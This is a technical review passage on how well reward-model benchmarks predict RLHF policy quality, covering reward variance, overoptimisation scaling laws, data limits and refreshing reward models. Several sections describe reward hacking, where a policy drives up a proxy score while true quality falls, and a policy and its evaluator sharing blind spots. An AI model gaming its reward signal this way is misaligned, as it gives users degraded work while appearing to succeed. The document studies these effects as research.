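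The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but every reward model that suited the policy and scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark brought it to about the DPO level.

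Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They had been built on a model from outside the policy's lineage, or trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished network. Some developers still use finished reward models. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a ready-made Skywork reward model for its RLHF stage.

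Other benchmarks also have a mixed record of predicting how good the trained policies will be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between its measurements and human preferences for the trained policies, but Lai and colleagues note that those policies came from DPO on fixed data. According to *UXBench Pro* (2026), the RMB benchmark team found only a weak correlation between pairwise accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers preferences that differ between users, reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and two other benchmarks did worse.

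### Reward variance

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" by Razin and colleagues offers an explanation of why a reward model's accuracy is such a poor predictor of how well PPO training works. PPO, like other policy-gradient methods, makes responses with above-average scores more likely. If all the sampled responses have nearly the same score, the policy learns little from them, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

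Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

Var = E[ ( r(x, y) − r̄ )² ]

where y is a response drawn from the policy and r̄ is the average score of such responses. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses. A wide gap between two responses that the policy never writes adds nothing to it.

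The link to training speed is easiest to see in a policy that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Raising the logit makes that response more likely. A small increase in the logit of y changes the average score at the rate

π(y|x) · ( r(x, y) − r̄ )

The absolute values of these rates add up to the average distance between a score and the mean, which is at most the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). If the standard deviation is 0.01, that sum is at most 0.01, so no small change to the policy changes the average score much. Researchers call such an objective flat. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, because its slope is zero there.

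For language models, where all the responses share the network's parameters, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × ( average reward variance )^(−1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, and the variance is measured for the starting policy. The constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

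The proof shows that low reward variance makes both the initial slope of the training objective and its higher derivatives small, so the slope can't steepen quickly. This sets a minimum training time for gains in the true reward as well as in the proxy. High variance does not guarantee fast training, because the bound is only a minimum.

### How a perfectly accurate model can be slow

Suppose scores must lie between −1 and 1, and a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The policy writes A, B and C about a third of the time each and almost never writes D, which is gibberish.

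| Response | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.99 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| D | −5 | −1.00 | −1.0 |
| Accuracy over all pairs | | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.39 |

Model 1 ranks everything correctly but uses nearly its whole range to separate gibberish from normal text. Model 2 puts B and C in the wrong order. If the policy has one logit per response, training on Model 2 initially raises the average true reward 25 times as fast as training on Model 1, because Model 2 clearly separates A from the other likely responses.

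Multiplying Model 1's scores by 100 would remove this disadvantage if developers could calculate the slope exactly. In practice they estimate the slope from a limited number of sampled responses, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale and found in preliminary tests that enlarging the scores did not change the pattern.

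They prove an extreme version of the example for policies with one logit per response. For any starting policy, training on some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on another that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly raises it quickly. The second model works because it scores one good response far above everything else. How quickly the true reward rises still depends on how often the policy initially writes that response.

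The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained, so no single ranking of reward models is right for every policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to a particular good proof, and another only to a different, equally good proof. A policy that sometimes writes the first proof but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second proof but almost never the first.

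### An experiment with Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a gold reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward, and trained five proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in the share of prompts that had on-policy pairs, meaning pairs of responses generated by the starting policy. The other prompts had pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, which are off-policy because other models generated them.

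A sixth reward model was made by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. Policies were then trained for six epochs with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by true gain after one epoch |
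|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Gold reward model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

The ranks in the last column follow from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report. The perfectly accurate model, whose scores were squeezed close together, ranked below four of the five proxies, whose on-policy accuracy was at most 66%. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

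Across the six ranked models, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the proxy reward after one epoch and at 0.83 with the gain in the gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gold gain, at −0.28 on-policy and −0.51 off-policy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Both matter because variance determines how fast the proxy reward can rise, and accuracy determines how much of that rise carries over to the gold reward.

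These correlations rest on only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow. The five ordinary proxies rank in the same order by on-policy accuracy and by variance, so the experiment can't separate the two effects among them. The experiment shows that low variance can cancel the benefit of accuracy, but not how often this happens with the reward models developers build.

A benchmark's usefulness depends on which responses it contains. The proxy trained without on-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five, so it would have looked best on an ordinary benchmark, but it produced the smallest gain in true reward. During training, a reward model scores only responses the policy generates. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy tended to be poor training targets and to cause reward hacking, in which the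 proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. The proxy trained on an even mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs gave the best early result.

In another experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models. The reward model that raised true reward the most varied by policy. The least accurate of the four on the original RewardBench (a score of 65.4) had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but this did not lead to a higher true reward.

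High variance can therefore also speed up reward hacking. Razin and colleagues' policies had at most 3 billion parameters and trained for only a few epochs, when a reward model that raises reward quickly but is inaccurate does best. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. More accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. The true reward in these experiments was only the score from a gold reward model.

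How to train reward models for higher variance is an open question. Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger margins between preferred and rejected responses. Developers can also choose prompts on which the scores already vary, as *MMR1* (2025) does when training models to reason about images and text. *MMR1* also complements the time bound with a proof that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

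### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, examines which of a reward model's mistakes matter. It points out that the push on each response's logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average is −0.44, so the push on the mediocre response is about 26 times as strong as the push on the best one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time.

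A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 would avoid this trap, so the error would help. Other errors make almost no difference, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes, or for a bad response that still scores below average. The harmful errors give bad responses above-average scores, even if no bad response gets the highest score.

Shang and colleagues used this to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training will generally make those responses less likely. They trained four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 public reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. So even a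 measure designed for policy gradients and calculated for each policy was a poor way to choose among real reward models.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasoning, which can also be checked. Lai and colleagues used two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs. The two models had scored 87.9 and 88.5 on the pairwise version of RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

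The difference was visible in the written judgements, each of which a stronger language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B gave reasons that missed the point for 20.1% of its correct verdicts, compared with 36.7% for RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if the reasoning also matched. Across the judges they used for training, this stricter score correlated at 0.92 with the quality of the resulting policies, compared with 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Much of the difference seems to come from the collapsed run with RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of about 0.81 for the stricter score and 0.66 for ordinary accuracy, and two of those six had also been trained to satisfy this kind of check. The stricter score still looks useful for spotting a judge that will fail badly, but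 the evidence that it can rank good judges is weak.

### Other ways of using a reward model

The results about reward variance and helpful errors concern policy-gradient training. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal because it always picks the response with the highest true reward among the n. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than PPO results. The reward model still needs to be accurate on the policy's own responses, since it chooses among those.

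Training on a judge's verdicts alone also discards how much better one response is than the other, but even then, high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and a judge picks the better one. Some judges reasoned before answering and others gave only a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labeled the training data for these judges and later rated the policies.

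The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but the judges that didn't reason produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within a single training run, too, a judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the same judge saved later, at 82.3%. The benchmark contained stories written by people, but while training a policy the judges had to compare stories written by that policy as it changed.

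The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, and may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 of them, too close to half to confirm the advantage of those judges. In one of the settings where verdict-only judges had done better, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line.

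## How far a reward model can be optimised

When a policy trains against a reward model for too long, its score keeps rising but the true reward levels off or falls. Researchers have measured how this overoptimisation depends on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

Suppose a reward model's score equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are each normally distributed across responses with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses raises the score by about 3.5 points on average, but the true reward by only about 1.8. The other half of the gain is error, because picking by score favours responses with large positive errors as much as it favours good responses.

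*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for the share of the gain that is real, which is the variance of the true reward divided by the combined variance of the reward and the error. Halving the error's standard deviation in the example would raise that share from 50% to 80%. With errors like these, a higher score still means a higher expected true reward. Selection alone therefore leaves the policy no worse than before, though not as good as its score suggests.

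Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to the policy moving away from the responses in the preference data. If the reward model favours length, for example, a policy can write answers far longer than any that raters compared, and the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen policies write such long answers even when a short one would have been better.

### The scaling laws of 2022

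Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold reward model. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even picking the best of 60,000 responses moves the policy only about 10 nats. A different formula fitted each method. The last two columns of the table come from the peak of each curve.

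| Method | Gain in gold score at distance d | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains erode. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small changes to the policy.

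Larger reward models could be optimised further before the gain peaked. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with reward model size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. A small drop in β can have a large effect. For example, if α were 0.5, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise the gain there from 0.90 to 1.55.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from training. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

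Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The main PPO runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no higher gold score, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. They cautioned that the result could depend heavily on the training settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some later developers have dropped the penalty.

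Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain.

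Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement over training once, but training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. α and β did not follow a simple formula as the amount of data grew.

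### The ceiling set by the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

When K is smaller than log M, the KL budget limits the gain, which grows as √K, much like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K exceeds log M, the data limit the gain, and moving the policy further cannot help.

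The theory treats training as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Raters compare M pairs, which developers choose without knowing anything about the rewards. The starting policy also ignores the rewards. The trained policy sees all the labels and picks a suitable response, and its average KL divergence from the starting policy must not exceed K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain over the average reward is at most

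σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof handles the two limits separately. The limit for the KL budget follows from a general inequality that bounds how much an average can change when a distribution moves by K nats. For normally distributed rewards, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the data, the argument is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. The policy therefore cannot do better than picking the best of those 2pM responses. The expected maximum of N independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the second limit. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of an average response.)

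The other half of the proof shows that a policy can come close to this ceiling. Developers take about √(2M) responses and have raters compare every pair once, which takes at most M comparisons and gives the full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of s suitable responses from this set, where s is at most exp(K), and gives the highest-ranked one. This uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its limit of K nats, and its gain is close to σ√(2 log s).

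If raters choose with Bradley-Terry noise, the policy ranks responses by their share of wins instead. The loss from ranking errors tends to zero as the set grows. This construction ranks only about √(2M) responses, while the upper limit allows 2M. Since log √M is half of log M, the results from the two halves of the proof differ by a factor of about √2 when the amount of data is the limiting factor.

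The returns to more data are therefore small. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%. Doubling the ceiling from its level at 10,000 comparisons would take 10^16 comparisons. The returns are somewhat better when the fraction p is small. If only 1% of the compared responses are relevant to a typical prompt, the same increase in data raises log(pM) from 4.6 to 9.2 and the ceiling by about 41%.

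The formula also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). This assumes the policy uses its divergence efficiently. PPO does not, so a PPO run may need a larger budget to reach the same ceiling.

### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy. They then paired the responses, using each one only once, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, adding all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

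They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached for any n up to that number. They also reweighted the same responses with the closed-form policy formula to approximate ideal KL-regularised training. They fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to ten proxies in each setting. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the curve explains.

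| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

The fit was 97% to 99% with exact labels and about 95% to 96% with Bradley-Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. Curves in which the gain grew as M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n sampling, their R² values were 0.571 and 0.803.

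The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M fitted about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, the square root fitted better when labels were exact. The experiment strongly supports very slow, roughly logarithmic growth but doesn't establish its exact form. The researchers also trained no policies and used labels from a gold model instead of people.

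The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so comparing two responses provides no information about a third. This is far from the conditions of the experiment. A reward model is useful because it generalises to responses nobody has compared, and all the test responses were of that kind. If the assumption held exactly, the theorem would rule out any gain on them. The theory's success is therefore better evidence that training resembles choosing among a limited number of independent options than that the theory is literally true.

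The reward of the best of N responses grows in proportion to √(log N) if rewards are normally distributed, but in proportion to log N if they have an exponential upper tail. For the four test prompts that the researchers examined, the gold scores were not normally distributed and had longer tails on the low side.

The theorem doesn't explain the decline in true reward either. Its ideal policy uses the best possible estimate of each reward, so extra optimisation stops helping but does no harm. The decline comes from errors in a real reward model, which can be large on responses outside its training data.

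### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts. The answer's true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. Every other response has a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model predicts correctly. The reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.0001, so a test on ordinary responses would almost certainly miss the problem.

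When β falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of the time the closed-form policy gives the bad answer rises from 1.5% to 69%. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.84, while the average true reward falls to 0.16.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on this kind of damage. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap between a policy's average score and its average true reward is at most

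C · √( average squared error on the training distribution )

The factor C measures how far the policy has moved from the responses used to fit the reward model. If those responses came from the reference policy and the prompts come from the same distribution, C is the square root of the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's responses. In the example at β = 0.05, C is about 69 and the root mean squared error is 0.01. Their product gives a limit of 0.69, which equals the actual gap.

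The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so C is at least exp(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 10 nats, C is at least 148, so the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution would have to be below 0.007 for the limit to rule anything out. Developers also cannot compute that error, because it depends on the true reward. The result is more useful for explaining how damage grows than as a guarantee.

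Tang and colleagues add two other sources of error. One is the limited sample of prompts and responses used to evaluate the policy. The other comes from clipping extreme log-ratios in the KL penalty, which developers do to keep training stable. A larger test sample reduces only the sampling error. To reduce C, developers need preference data closer to what the current policy writes, or prompts closer to those it will receive.

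Even unlimited data from the starting policy may not be enough. Suppose the best answers have 300 words, but the reward model can only reward or penalise length at a constant rate. If every labelled answer has between 100 and 200 words, the model will learn to favour longer answers, however many comparisons it sees. Comparisons of answers longer than 300 words would teach it to favour shorter ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that when a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's responses usually differs from the one that best fits a later policy's. Training may therefore never reach the best policy.

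They cite a paper by Lukas Fluri and colleagues with the wider point as its title, "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy available.

### Collecting new labels during training

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and refit the reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by

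β · d · log k

Two rounds would add 0.69βd, three 1.10βd and four 1.39βd, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances can be added together. It also implies that new labels don't reduce the losses from selecting on random error, which α accounts for.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested refreshing over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies with 70 or 160 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

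In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and none eliminated overoptimisation.

Fitting the reward model to the pooled comparisons from every round worked best. Part of that advantage must come from having up to four times as much data. But reward models fitted only to the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round model, so newer responses help even when the amount of data stays the same. Pooling makes each refit take more compute, since the training set grows with every round. For small models, averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one.

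The most reliable way to start each round was to return to the original fine-tuned policy and train it again with the improved reward model. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with an updated reward model. However, restarting discards the earlier policy training and limits how far the policy can eventually improve.

### Refreshing without new labels

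Collecting human judgements in every round is slow and expensive, so some methods reuse the labels developers already have. Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model to the original comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. To weight a pair, they divide each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy, then multiply the two ratios. If one response has become ten times as likely and the other twice as likely, the pair's weight is 20.

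They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate on the latest policy's outputs. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time according to a gold model. With two refits, the rate rose to 73.6%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter chatbot policy, it rose from 66.1% to 69.5%.

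Most of this gain may come from the change to the KL penalty. In a separate test, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the moving penalty won 67.5%, and the method with one refit won 68.6%. A second refit increased the win rate to 71.7%. The weights also varied so much that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of 20 into about 1.003, so the refitted reward model was trained on nearly the same data as before.

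*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every policy step. The reward model takes the policy's final-layer hidden states as input, as well as the text. A small added module extracts information from these states, and its influence on the score grows during training.

After each step, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats them as a preferred and a rejected response, and trains on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term spreads out the scores within each group of responses, because the scores otherwise tend to become nearly equal late in training. This training updates only the added module and the scoring head.

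The table compares R2M with other ways of using the same reward model. All the policies were trained with RLOO. The chat figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Reward model | Chat, Qwen2.5 3B | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Fixed, with extra training beforehand | 22.8% | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated during training | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
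| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy. Huang and colleagues report that the method takes only slightly more time and memory than ordinary RLOO, and far less than updating the whole reward model. The increase is small because the policy computes its hidden states anyway and most of the reward model stays frozen.

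R2M's weakness is that it creates its own labels. If the policy has found a kind of bad response that the reward model overrates, such a response is likely to score highest, and the next update will treat it as preferred. The accuracy gains don't rule this out, because the UltraFeedback responses came from other models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots.

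Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead use judgements from outside the reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In their method, Dynalize, a language model periodically reads the policy's recent responses and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every response.

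The researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained the policy on the reward model alone, without Dynalize's penalties, the score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Habits that the reward model encouraged spread to most responses, and even to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model did not score. Dynalize suppressed these habits, allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results. It still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found.
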